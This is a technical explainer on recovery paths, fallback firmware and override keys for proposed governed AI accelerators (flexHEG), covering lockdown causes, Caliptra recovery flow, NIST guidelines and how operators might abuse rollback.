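# Recovery paths and emergency override keys for AI chips that have locked themselves down

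## How a governed AI chip can lock itself down, and which repairs can reach it

AI accelerators are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run large AI models, often with thousands working in a single data centre. A governed accelerator is a proposed version with built-in means to check and enforce rules about its use. A rule might cap the computation used to train any one model, or prevent the chip from running outside certain countries. Much of the interest comes from people thinking about agreements between rival states, where neither side trusts the other's assurances and each would rather rely on hardware that both have inspected.

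A governed AI chip is in lockdown whenever it refuses useful work, whether because of a fault or a deliberate rule. It can lock down when it shouldn't, for example because its rules contain a mistake or because its permission to run lapses while the office that renews permissions is offline. A recovery path is a way to bring a locked chip back under approved rules and approved firmware, the low-level code that a device runs beneath its ordinary software. Chips without recovery paths would be hard to sell, since one bad update could idle a whole data centre. But the person carrying out the repair may be the person the rules are meant to restrain, and a procedure for loading new code into a locked chip could also be used to load code that omits the rules.

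### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such chip in detail, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The design adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an ordinary accelerator. The guarantee processor, which is small, auditable and ideally open-source, sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, and it can stop the chip from working. The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, and it reveals tampering or responds to it. Several AI chips may share one enclosure and one guarantee processor, in which case a single fault would presumably lock all of them.

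In its mildest configuration, the guarantee processor only signs statements with a private cryptographic key it holds, for instance that a certain model took less than a stated amount of computation to train. Engineers call a signed report of which firmware and settings a chip is running an attestation. The guarantee processor can also be configured to enforce rules, in which case the firmware holds a ruleset and the processor blocks any operation that would break it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion volume on engineering, calls for this blocking to be non-destructive, so an ordinary refusal should leave the chip idle and intact.

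Rulesets can change after the chip leaves the factory. The rule authority is the party or group whose signatures the chip accepts for such changes, and it could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Petrie and Aarne require k-of-n approval, in which the chip installs an update if and only if at least k of n pre-specified key holders have signed it. Different kinds of update may need different signatories, and an update may also change the conditions for accepting later ones.

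Two protections used in existing devices would guard the firmware. With secure boot, a device checks the signature on its firmware when it starts and runs nothing unsigned. With rollback protection, it also compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and rejects versions that are too old, which stops an attacker from reinstalling a release with a known vulnerability. Because both work by blocking code from running, either can cause a lockdown.

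An operator (whoever owns or runs the machines) who dislikes a new rule could decline to install the firmware update that contains it. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that the guarantee processor block the chip unless it installs an update at regular, adjustable intervals, such as every three months. The operating licence, a signed permission that expires after a set time, adds another deadline. The authority withdraws it by not issuing the next one. Depending on the configuration, a chip without a current licence stops altogether or loses only certain uses, such as very large training runs. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and could block a message ordering it to stop, but blocking messages would not give the chip the newly signed licence it needs to keep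 running normally.

An authority could tie these two deadlines together by writing a minimum firmware version into each licence. This would close a loophole, but a chip with outdated firmware would need an update before it could use a new licence.

All of the enforcement is optional. For buyers who want chips that never have to phone home, Petrie and colleagues think it is probably best to configure the chips for verification, perhaps with some voluntary commitments, and leave out forced updates. Such chips would have far fewer ways to lock up, but they would only help others notice violations, not prevent them.

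### What exists today

Governed accelerators in this full sense are still proposals. Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that versions with the new parts built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ungoverned chips in frontier AI development, from the day a manufacturer starts work. The nearest thing in American law would be the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, but would not switch them off. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The text of the package had not been released a day later. A campaign page supporting the Act, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's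 *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A critical commentary, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, objects that the bill would also order a study of further mechanisms, including ones that degrade or disable chips. The two descriptions are compatible, because the bill can order a study of such mechanisms without requiring chips to have them.

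Location checks can break, and the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows for repairs. It would require companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm, but would allow a reasonable time to "verify or repair" the mechanism, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, announced a location check on its own initiative on 30 November 2026. It will require neoclouds outside the United States (newer companies that rent out GPUs) to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of its products and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. But Nvidia has opposed mechanisms for disabling chips, saying in August 2025 that its products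 "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

### Four kinds of lockdown

A locked chip does no work for its operator, whatever the cause, but the repair depends heavily on why it locked. Four causes account for most of what could go wrong with a design like flexHEG.

The simplest kind of lockdown is a boot failure. Power may fail halfway through an update, storage may decay, or secure boot may halt because a signature does not match. A version number below the rollback limit also stops the boot, even when the firmware itself is sound. In all these cases, the guarantee processor never runs its own code, so it can neither download a correction nor sign a report of what went wrong. Any repair has to start from the boot ROM, which is the first code a chip runs and which nobody can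 change after manufacture, or from a separate processor.

If a rule is faulty, the firmware starts normally but then enforces something its makers did not intend. Such a fault is likely to arise in counting computation. To measure the computation used to train a model across many chips, guarantee processors would exchange signed receipts and add them up, and Petrie and colleagues point out that this requires detailed tracking to avoid counting the same work twice. A counter that did count work twice would halt a permitted training run well below the real limit. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include keeping false positives rare, which implies that some will occur.

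A chip in this state still has a working processor and network connection, so a corrected ruleset can usually reach it normally. Writing, testing and signing the correction takes time, possibly a lot if several governments have to sign. Two variants are harder to repair. An update may change the conditions for accepting later updates, so a mistake in those conditions could leave a chip that otherwise works but rejects every correction. The other variant involves what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments, where an owner voluntarily places chips under a ruleset for a fixed period and cannot revoke it. If that ruleset has a bug, it may be impossible to fix until the period ends, unless the commitment allowed for repairs.

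A chip with no fault can still lock itself down if its licence expires before a renewal arrives. The cause may be a cut cable, an outage in the authority's signing service, or an authority that has ceased to function. A missed update deadline has much the same effect, as do location rules that put a chip into a restricted mode when it gets no answer from a trusted landmark. A landmark is a server at a known place whose response time shows roughly how far away the chip is.

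How often chips lock down by accident depends on how long licences last. Suppose a licence runs for 90 days and the chip fetches a new one every 30. If the chip loses contact, it has between 60 and 90 days left, so it can keep running through any outage shorter than 60 days. An operator who decides to defy the authority has the same 60 to 90 days of unhindered use. Shorter licences therefore tighten control but make accidental lockdowns more common. The risk also depends on who issues the licences. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that any one of several governments could grant, which would keep chips running if one issuer were lost. They also mention licences that need approval from all or a majority of a group, which would make accidental expiry more likely. They suggest that an unlicensed chip could drop to a baseline ruleset, a minimum of permitted uses that nobody can revoke, instead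 of shutting down completely.

All this depends on the chip knowing the date. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement. A clock that runs fast would make a valid licence expire early, and an operator who could hold the clock back could extend a licence indefinitely.

The last cause is the tamper response. When sensors in the enclosure detect an attempt to get in, the response wipes the secret information on both the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the private key that signs the chip's statements. The designers leave open a harsher option, which would also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip to disable it permanently. For early, makeshift versions, they suggest that the system could wipe its boot code.

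Blown fuses are physical damage, so no message can repair them. A factory could in principle write a new key to replace a wiped one, but the old key was the evidence that the chip was still the sealed device its makers had certified. Once the tamper response has fired, someone may have opened the enclosure and altered the circuits, and a new key would let the altered chip pass as the certified one. To rule that out, a trusted party would have to take the chip back, open it, inspect it and reseal it, which would probably cost so much that a new chip is the better choice. A procedure for writing new keys in the field would do harm, because it would give an intruder the working key that the wipe was meant to deny. So the tamper response generally means replacement, and a false alarm destroys a healthy and expensive device. If several AI chips share the enclosure, it may destroy all of them.

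Because the tamper response can destroy a chip, it matters who can trigger it. Petrie and colleagues keep tamper detection and response self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. A hacker who took over the guarantee processor, or a government that controlled its updates, could still stop chips from working through the rules it enforces, but could not remotely destroy a country's stock of accelerators. The separation should also mean that a software bug that locks every chip in a fleet leaves them physically intact, which makes recovery worth planning for.

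Some configurations omit the tamper response. Petrie and Aarne say that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough when the aim is to verify claims. Permanent disablement is needed when the parties want guarantees about what the chips will do in future, because an owner could otherwise openly break the guarantee system and keep using the chips.

### Which repair reaches which lockdown

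An in-band repair reaches the chip through its normal software and network connection, as a routine update does. An out-of-band repair uses a channel that depends on neither, such as a separate management port or a technician with a storage device. In-band repair is cheap and can reach thousands of machines at once, but only if the locked chip still works well enough to receive and apply it.

Other computers already have several mechanisms that could help a locked-down AI chip recover. A device may keep two firmware banks, storage areas that each hold a complete firmware image, and start from the second when the first fails. It may have a recovery mode in which the boot ROM accepts a repair image from outside. Servers usually contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff manage the machine even when its main system is down. An override token is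 a signed message that tells the chip to suspend or relax a rule. The table below shows which of these mechanisms could help with each of the four lockdowns. Its entries are inferred from how the parts work, because no fleet of governed chips exists on which to test them.

| Repair | Boot failure | Faulty rule | Expired licence | Tamper response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed update over the network | No: no running code to install it | Yes, unless the fault blocks updates | No, while the authority is out of reach | No |
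| Second firmware bank | Yes, if that copy is sound and not too old | Only if the fault arrived with the latest image | No | No |
| Boot-time recovery mode | Yes | Yes, if staff can force the chip into it | No: sound firmware still asks for a licence | No |
| BMC as a carrier | Yes, together with a recovery mode | Yes, for a corrected ruleset or image | Yes, if someone can obtain a licence by another route | No |
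| New licence delivered by hand | No | No | Yes | No |
| Override token | Only if the boot ROM can check it | Yes, by suspending the rule | Yes, by waiving the licence | No |
| Replacing the chip | Yes | Yes, if the new chip has corrected rules | Only if the new chip has a licence | Yes |

A technician has to diagnose the fault before attempting any of these repairs. A chip with a faulty rule or an expired licence can still sign an attestation of its condition that others will trust, but it cannot do so after a boot failure or a key wipe. Those two failures may look the same from outside, though a boot failure is perhaps an hour's work and a key wipe a write-off, so the technician would need a separate indicator that the tamper response had fired.

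The expired-licence column also differs from the others. Better firmware can't unlock a chip whose licence has expired, because the existing firmware is already working as intended. The chip needs a new signature, either on an ordinary licence delivered by an unusual route or on an order to run without one.

### Recovery and override

Both of those signatures get the chip running again, but they leave different rules in force. Recovery restores the chip to rules and firmware that the authority currently approves. An override, which engineers often call break-glass access, suspends or relaxes the rules themselves. For example, delivering a licence on a memory stick is recovery, because the chip restarts under the same rules as before, whereas issuing a token that waives the licence is an override.

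Recovery should need no new permission, because the authority has already signed whatever the repair installs. In principle, anyone could start it, or the chip could start it automatically. Even someone trying to evade the rules would gain nothing by starting a recovery, because the chip would come back under the same constraints. An override, by contrast, deserves suspicion every time, even in a genuine emergency, and someone must be accountable for granting it.

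A repair that restores old rules can also act as an override. Suppose version 6 of a ruleset let operators split a large training run into pieces that each fell under the limit, and version 7 closed that loophole. If version 7 crashes, returning to version 6 looks like recovery, and every signature involved is genuine. But while the chip runs version 6, the loophole is open again, and the operator has in effect obtained an override without asking for one. Rollback protection would prevent this by refusing version 6, though the chip would then stay locked until somebody signed a version 8.

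### The operator as a possible adversary

In ordinary computing, people rarely need to worry about who benefits from a recovery procedure, because a dead server's administrator, manufacturer and users all want it working again. If the administrator misuses the procedure to install unapproved software on the company's own machine, the manufacturer may void the warranty, but there are usually no further consequences.

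The operator of governed accelerators loses the most from a lockdown and may also gain the most from a chip without rules. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that could resist highly motivated states, and Petrie and Aarne plan for both covert attackers, who are deterred by the risk of discovery, and overt attackers, who don't mind being seen. Either kind may own the building that houses the chips, which gives them time, privacy and plenty of chips to practise on. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On a device without protection against this, the check wrongly passes. A recovery mode that the operator can enter at will would let them attempt this attack repeatedly.

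The authority also has trouble telling whether an operator's need is real. Licences work as an off-switch because a chip stops when no new licence arrives, so the authority sees the same evidence whether an honest operator's cable has been severed or a dishonest operator has unplugged it. Either operator can say that hospitals depend on the machines. The authority loses its off-switch if it always relents, but if it never does, it will eventually shut down an operator who did nothing wrong.

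Operators also have reason to be suspicious. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever controls the landmarks for location checks could shut down a particular chip by not answering it, and they propose anonymous requests and landmarks run by several states as partial remedies. An operator who fears such a shutdown will want a way to restart the chips without going through the authority, which may be the best argument for letting someone else hold override keys.

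The designer of a recovery path has to allow for the possibility that someone caused the failure deliberately. For example, if a chip returns to its previous firmware whenever an update fails, an operator who prefers the previous rules can keep them by cutting the power during each update.

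## Falling back automatically to a second copy of the firmware

A chip can return to its previous firmware only if it still has a copy. Many devices therefore have two firmware banks and run from one at a time. An update, known as an A/B update, goes into the idle bank and leaves the working firmware untouched until the new version has started successfully. Once the new image has arrived, the procedure needs neither a technician nor a network, and thousands of chips can do it at once. That probably makes it the cheapest recovery path a governed accelerator could have. It works well against boot failures but does little about faulty rules, and it can help an operator keep old rules that an update was meant to replace.

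### Booting an update on trial

CHIPS Alliance's *Firmware Update* describes a two-bank scheme for Caliptra, an open-source security block that manufacturers build into their chips. *Boot Loader*, the design document for MCUboot, adds a trial period. MCUboot is an open-source bootloader, the small program that chooses a firmware image and starts it. Together they give the following procedure:

1. The running firmware downloads the new image into a staging area.
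2. The device verifies the image. Caliptra computes a cryptographic hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the image changes) and compares this with the hash in a signed list.
3. The running firmware copies the image into the idle bank.
4. It edits a small table in storage so that the idle bank becomes the active one, and the device restarts.
5. The bootloader starts the new image on trial and counts the attempt. Caliptra's example table has room for up to 15 attempts per bank, and for a note of whether the bank has booted successfully.
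6. If the new firmware runs properly, it marks itself as good, and the bootloader goes on choosing it. If the mark is missing, the bootloader returns to the old bank.

Some devices write the image into the idle bank first and verify it there, which is equally safe as long as nothing starts the image before verification finishes. Devices also differ in how many failed starts they allow. MCUboot returns to the old image at the next restart if it finds no mark confirming that the new one works, while a device with a counter can allow several attempts in case the first failure had a temporary cause.

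Counting boot attempts only works if each failed attempt ends. A crash usually restarts the device and returns control to the bootloader, but firmware that hangs could stay hung forever. The usual remedy is a watchdog timer, a hardware countdown that working firmware keeps resetting and that restarts the device if it reaches zero. Caliptra's companion microcontroller has one for the earliest stage of booting, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*.

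Both banks can still fail. They may share one flash memory chip, which CHIPS Alliance notes is a single point of failure. A fault may also appear only after the next update has overwritten the last good copy. Many designs therefore include a golden image, a last-resort copy that ordinary updates do not change.

Tenstorrent, a maker of AI accelerators, uses both arrangements on its Blackhole cards. Tenstorrent's *Bootloader Architecture* explains that a separate microcontroller on the card swaps between an old and a new image, much as in the procedure above. The accelerator chip itself has only one everyday image, which each update overwrites, and a recovery image that normal updates don't touch. If a new everyday image doesn't confirm itself after booting, the bootloader erases it and starts the recovery image at the next restart. There is also a spare copy of the bootloader, in case the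 table that points to the first copy is damaged.

The owner of a Blackhole card can overwrite its recovery image, because software on the host computer can write to any part of the external flash memory, including the bootloader and both firmware images. That is reasonable in an ordinary product, where the owner has no motive to sabotage the recovery image. On a governed chip, the recovery image would need storage that the operator's software can't write to, and the boot ROM would have to check the image's signature at every start.

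A golden image that shipped with the chip may also be several years old when it is needed, with every vulnerability found in the meantime. The chip maker Microchip describes two ways to limit this problem. In *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, the recovery image can be a cut-down firmware that only starts a full update. In *Recovery from the Latest Firmware Version*, the device keeps its latest release as the recovery copy and write-protects it except during an authorised download. The cut-down image seems the better fit for a governed chip, because it has less code that could go wrong and cannot run AI workloads. A copy of the latest release would contain the same faulty rule as the release itself.

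### What NIST asks of such mechanisms

The usual benchmark for firmware recovery is Special Publication 800-193 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The public draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) set out numbered requirements, and the final version (Regenscheid, 2018) has the same three aims of protection, detection and recovery. The draft distinguishes between what a device "shall" do and what it "should" do, and this difference matters for governance.

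Under the protection requirements, a device must verify a digital signature before an update takes effect, and nothing except this update mechanism may change the stored firmware. The draft makes one exception, for a person physically at the machine. The update mechanism must also be able to block an unauthorised return to a genuine older version with a security weakness. If an update replaces part of the update mechanism, a power cut halfway through must not leave the device beyond repair.

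Detection means checking the firmware's signature or hash before running it. The checking code must remain trustworthy even after a successful attack on the firmware and be able to start a recovery when it finds corruption. Watchdog timers are an optional supplement, useful for problems that a signature check can't detect.

The central requirement for recovery is that an attack that corrupts the main image must not make the device unrecoverable. The device must be able to obtain an authentic image from a protected local copy or from elsewhere, and it must verify an image from elsewhere before restoring it. The recovery image should have protection that doesn't depend on the running firmware. The draft also says devices should log recoveries, but may carry them out without notifying anyone.

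Regenscheid wrote these requirements for machines whose administrators want them to be secure. A governed chip could meet all of them and still give its operator an easy way to return to old rules. During recovery, a device only *should* guard against returning to a vulnerable version, whereas its ordinary update mechanism *shall* be able to do so. Administrators should also be able to force a recovery at any time. On some devices, someone who is physically present can install an older image on a device that otherwise blocks them. Regenscheid acknowledges that this last feature exposes a device to rogue administrators and leaves the remedy to physical security, which the operator of a governed chip usually provides. A standard for governed chips would need to change the "should" on older versions to "shall", make logging compulsory, and remove the exception for people on site.

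Even a strict requirement depends on correct code. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) records a flaw in Caliptra's update mechanism that the project published in June 2026. The flaw affected live updates, which replace the firmware of Caliptra's companion microcontroller without fully restarting the chip. That microcontroller provides recovery services to the rest of the chip. The security block's firmware did not correctly check the return value of one of its functions, so an attacker could bypass its verification of the new firmware. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) lists versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0 as affected and versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as unaffected, and credits researchers at Nvidia.

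OSV rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. The score would be higher if the attacker did not need extensive privileges and access from nearby. Most attackers of an ordinary data centre lack these, but the operator of a governed chip would have both from the start. After a chip installs the corrected firmware, its other bank still holds the flawed version with a genuine signature, so a single failed boot brings the flaw back unless something stops the chip from starting that version.

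### A faulty rule boots perfectly

A trial boot shows only that the firmware starts. Suppose version 7 of a ruleset counts some computation twice, the error described in section 1. The image has a valid signature, boots, resets its watchdog on time and marks itself as good. Two weeks later, it halts a training run that the rules allow. By then the boot counter has recorded a success, and nothing in the procedure will return the chip to version 6.

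The designer could make the trial harder to pass. Version 7 might stay on trial until the chip has completed a day of useful work, and the chip might go back to version 6 if version 7 refuses too many jobs. This would catch many faulty rules. But a guarantee processor is meant to refuse some jobs, and the health check cannot independently verify whether a refusal was right. An operator who preferred version 6 could submit work that version 7 forbids. Version 7 would correctly refuse it, the check would count the refusals as a malfunction, and the chip would restore the old rules. Any test based on the operator's jobs has this weakness, because the operator chooses the jobs.

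A test with fixed contents would be more robust. With each update, the rule authority could sign a set of sample jobs, some that the new rules should allow and some that they should block, and the chip could run these before marking the image as good. The operator could not alter the samples without invalidating the signature. Nobody seems to have proposed this specifically for governed chips. The test would catch a ruleset that blocks everything, but it would probably miss the double counting, which might appear only when thousands of chips have been exchanging receipts for weeks. A person has to notice faults like that, and the authority has to sign a correction.

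An operator can force a fallback even more simply by cutting the power, as section 1 mentioned. A boot counter counts boots that did not finish, and a chip that loses power halfway through booting looks much like one that crashed. If the limit is three attempts, an operator can return to the old bank by cutting the power during three boots. Raising the limit helps very little. At two minutes per attempt, even the 15 attempts that fit in Caliptra's example table would take only half an hour, and an honest operator with a broken image would have to wait just as long.

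A chip could perhaps monitor its supply voltage and leave interrupted boots out of the count. That would stop the crudest version of this attack, but someone with the machine in their own building has other ways to make a boot fail. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, assumes that a physical adversary can "trivially nullify" recovery and update mechanisms wherever they sit. The same adversary could also keep a chip in its fallback state by blocking every attempt to repair it. The designer should therefore assume that an operator can put the chip into fallback at will and hold it there, but the designer can still control which rules apply in that state.

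### Which rules the fallback image should carry

The fallback image could carry the previous ruleset, a throttled baseline ruleset, or no permission to do any work until someone repairs the chip.

An honest operator would want the previous ruleset because it has been in ordinary use for months, and the data centre would carry on almost as if the failed update had never arrived. But if the new version closed a loophole, falling back reopens it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the flexHEG volume on treaties, raises a version of this worry in which a state attests that it has installed the latest rules and then secretly returns to the old ones. The volume generally assumes that chips would prevent this.

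Expiry dates would limit the damage from a forced fallback. In that volume's basic scheme, operators must install updates before their current version expires, perhaps after only one month for the earliest and least tested versions. Suppose version 6 expires on 31 March and version 7 arrives on 10 March. An operator who forces a fallback straight away gets three more weeks of the old rules. But an honest operator whose copy of version 7 fails in April has no valid version to return to. The states that approve updates could extend the life of version 6, since the scheme allows extensions when they can't agree on a new version. If an extension needs very few signatures, though, one state could secretly sign one for its own data centres and keep falling back to the old rules there.

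Rollback protection relies on a version counter, which limits fallback differently depending on when it goes up. MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections* explains that a chip that raises the counter automatically after a successful boot can no longer return to the last good copy if a fault appears later, while a chip that waits for a signed command can still do so but remains open to deliberate rollback until the command arrives.

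An operator could block the command, so waiting for it is a poor choice for a governed chip. A more promising compromise is to separate the lowest acceptable version from the latest one. Microsoft's *Seamless crisis prevention and recovery* has computers compare new firmware with a "lowest supported" version, which need not be the installed one. A rule authority could leave this minimum unchanged when an update only repairs ordinary bugs, and have the chip raise it as soon as an update that tightens a rule has booted. Operators could then fall back from a botched repair but not from a new restriction. However, faulty rules are most likely to appear in new restrictions, so the chip would lose its fallback just when an honest operator might need it. The authority could still reissue the old code under a new version number, as MITRE notes vendors can do, but it would have to decide to do so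 and sign the result.

The baseline ruleset, an irrevocable minimum that Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, removes most of the incentive to cheat. An operator who forced a failed boot would gain no more freedom than they could get at any time by letting the operating licence lapse. The ruleset would also keep some useful work going during an unintended outage.

How much work a chip can do after falling back depends on what the baseline permits. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing any computation on clusters too small to be dangerous, because bad actors could find that much ungoverned computing power anyway. The chip would have to verify that its cluster is small and has only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside, or an operator could join many small clusters into a large one. They also suggest that authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, such as running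 a specific model with specific safeguards. A company that mainly answers users' questions with approved models might hardly notice a fallback to such a baseline, while a company training a frontier model would have to stop. If enough popular models were approved, most chips that run finished models could operate under the baseline all the time.

The permanent permission that makes a baseline attractive also makes it hard to correct. An authority can force an ordinary update because a chip that skips it stops working, but it can't force an update to the baseline this way, because the baseline keeps working after everything else has expired and nobody can revoke it. Petrie and Aarne warn that if researchers found security vulnerabilities in such a fallback version, nobody could patch them without the users' cooperation. If the check on cluster size had a bug that misread a thousand chips as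 eight, for example, operators who wanted to train large models could refuse the correction, force their chips into fallback and continue indefinitely. Signed workloads have a similar problem, because a model's dangers may become clear only long after an authority has irrevocably approved it.

Setting the baseline level is difficult even without bugs. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline would weaken governance and a very strict one would be almost the same as having none. The treaty volume concludes that a baseline would be technically very difficult in early versions of the technology, though designers could perhaps add one later.

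That leaves a fallback image that does no AI work. It would boot, sign an attestation of the chip's state, and download, verify and install a replacement. This is roughly Microchip's cut-down recovery firmware with a governance role. As long as the image can't start a workload, an operator gains nothing by forcing the chip into it, and a flaw in it would matter less than a flaw in a baseline. It would also make many boot failures much easier to repair, because a chip that would otherwise be unable to run any code would have a working processor and a network connection, and the authority could send it a correction in the ordinary way.

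The burden falls on honest operators, whose machines sit idle until a repair arrives. After a bad update to a whole fleet, every chip in a data centre could be left waiting while several governments review and sign a new version. Operators would reasonably ask for a promised response time, or for some form of baseline in case an authority never responds.

For a first generation of governed chips, the repair-only image still looks like the best default. The authority could allow a return to the previous version when an update changes no rules, and hold off on using the baseline until its designers have far more confidence in the code, since they may get only one chance to write it. But the repair-only image is also kept in storage that can decay. If it fails along with both banks, the chip can't start from its own storage and needs a repair image from outside.

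## Loading repair firmware through a boot-time recovery mode

When a chip has no usable firmware left in storage, its boot ROM has to get a firmware image from another machine, check it and start it. A boot-time recovery mode is the state in which the boot ROM waits for that image. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, requires in *Hardware Secure Boot* that a failed boot never leave a device unrecoverable and that every recovery path verify the signature on the code it loads.

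A recovery mode that meets both conditions can repair most boot failures without loosening any rules. The risk is that the boot ROM must accept outside data before any other protection is running, and nobody can fix flaws in the ROM after the chip leaves the factory.

### Caliptra and its control unit

Caliptra, the open-source security block from section 2, is a good public example of how this works. It is a root of trust, the hardware and first code that every later security check depends on. Engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to its specification, and CHIPS Alliance intends it for data-centre processors, accelerators, network cards and drives. The project publishes the circuit design and firmware, and expects manufacturers to use them unmodified.

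The full version has two main parts. Caliptra Core contains a small processor with its own boot ROM, cryptographic hardware, and a store for keys that software can use but not read. The Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), the companion microcontroller mentioned in section 2, runs code specific to each type of chip. At power-on, the MCU's boot ROM passes the Core settings from the chip's fuses, which are one-time switches that hold permanent values such as the fingerprint of a signing key. It also prepares the recovery interface. The MCU then waits. Its main firmware goes into memory that only the Core can write to at this stage, and the MCU can't run it until the Core has checked it.

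Manufacturers can also use the Core alone. It then records and reports what the chip boots, but other components have to handle updates and recovery.

Caliptra has no rules about AI workloads, so it is not a guarantee processor. In a governed chip, Caliptra or something similar could start the guarantee processor and make sure it runs approved firmware.

### The recovery procedure

The Open Compute Project's Secure Firmware Recovery standard defines the messages between a chip in recovery mode and the recovery initiator, which is the machine that sends the image, usually the server's management controller. CHIPS Alliance's *Recovery flow* describes an implementation based on a release candidate of version 1.1:

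1. The chip signals that it needs an image. It sets one status register to "recovery mode" and another to "awaiting image", with a number showing which image it wants. The initiator reads these registers and the chip's identity. None of this information has a signature, but a false answer would at worst lead the initiator to send an image that the chip rejects.
2. The initiator states the size of the image and sends it in chunks, which in Caliptra hold up to 256 bytes. Each transfer ends with a one-byte checksum, and the chip refuses further data while its buffer is full. The checksum catches electrical noise but not deliberate changes, because anyone can calculate a matching one. The chip therefore trusts neither the sender nor the wires.
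3. The chip reports that it has the whole image and is waiting for activation. It has not run any of it.
4. The initiator orders activation. This only tells the chip that it may go ahead, so the chip still doesn't need to trust the initiator.
5. The chip verifies the image. This step depends on the chip's own checking code, the values in its fuses and the people who hold the signing keys.
6. The chip reports success or an error, such as a failed signature check. If it needs another image, it returns to step 1 with the next number.

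The order to activate an image starts its verification, and the image runs only if it passes. An initiator that tries to activate a corrupt or malicious image gets an error code.

Caliptra goes through this procedure three times. First, the Core's boot ROM checks the Core's own firmware. That firmware then checks a signed list of approved code for the rest of the chip, and then the MCU's main firmware. After that, the MCU fetches everything else through an ordinary update protocol and has the Core approve each piece before it runs. A governed chip could load the guarantee processor's firmware and ruleset at this last stage.

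The boot ROM has to verify the first image without help from any earlier firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance, the image arrives with the public keys needed to verify it. The boot ROM hashes the manufacturer's keys and compares the result with a value in the fuses, so an attacker can't substitute different keys. It checks that the key in use has not been revoked, then verifies the manufacturer's and owner's signatures on a short header. The header contains a hash of a table of contents, and the table contains a hash of each piece of code, so the boot ROM can detect any change to the code. Finally, it compares the firmware's version number with the minimum in the fuses.

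None of these checks involves the sender's identity, so the sender needs no authority. CHIPS Alliance's *AXI driven Caliptra recovery flow* describes a variant in which the chip's own MCU supplies the image from local memory, and the Core's boot ROM works unchanged. A hostile operator's laptop could repair a governed chip as well as the authority's own server, since either can deliver only images that the key holders have signed.

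The sender can still keep the chip locked by withholding an image, or choose which image to send among those that would pass verification. If versions 6 and 7 of a ruleset both have valid signatures and meet the minimum version, whoever controls the sender decides which one the chip runs.

The status report in step 6 is also unsigned, so a rule authority in another country shouldn't rely on an operator relaying the message "recovery successful". The authority should request an attestation from the chip once the new firmware is running.

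### When every boot is a recovery

Some chips keep no firmware of their own in flash storage and use this procedure every time they start, which is called streaming boot or flashless boot. Sampath (2024) gives several reasons for this design in *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards*: malicious code can hide in a flash chip and survive a restart, flash wears out, and technicians usually can't replace it in the field. Caliptra's full version supports streaming boot, so its boot ROM uses the same steps for an ordinary start and for a repair.

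Sampath divides the loading into two stages to keep the boot ROM simple. A small first image arrives through the recovery interface and then loads the rest over a faster connection. The first stage can be slow, since a 200-kilobyte image takes about four seconds on a common type of management bus. A card on a server's main expansion bus normally has to respond within one second of a reset, so the server has to delay connecting to the chip until the chip's firmware has arrived.

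With streaming boot, staff can be confident that the recovery path works because the chip used it the last time it started. Streaming boot also removes the second firmware bank described in section 2, so an operator can no longer bring back old rules by cutting the power during an update. The chip requests an image again when power returns. But the operator usually controls the sender and can keep old images on it, so the version limit becomes the main defence against a return to old rules.

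The chip also depends on the sender. Sampath requires a chip to hold all the firmware it needs in its own memory once it is running, so a failed sender doesn't interrupt work in progress. But if the power is cut while the sender is down, every chip that relies on it will stay down until someone repairs or replaces the sender. Recovery also becomes routine, which is a drawback for governance. An authority could investigate a conventional chip that entered recovery mode forty times in a month, but on a streaming chip that might only mean forty restarts.

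### How a chip enters recovery mode

A boot ROM can enter recovery mode by itself when it finds no valid firmware. The Open Compute Project requires the device to then keep trying every interface from which it may load firmware, and says it should log or signal each failed attempt. A person at the machine may also be able to force recovery mode with a button or a pin on the circuit board. Chromium's *Firmware Boot and Recovery* describes a user manually starting recovery mode, with the recovery firmware in read-only storage so that an update can't damage it. A reset command in the recovery standard can also make a chip enter recovery mode at its next restart, and the standard includes an error code for chips on which an administrator may have disabled the mode.

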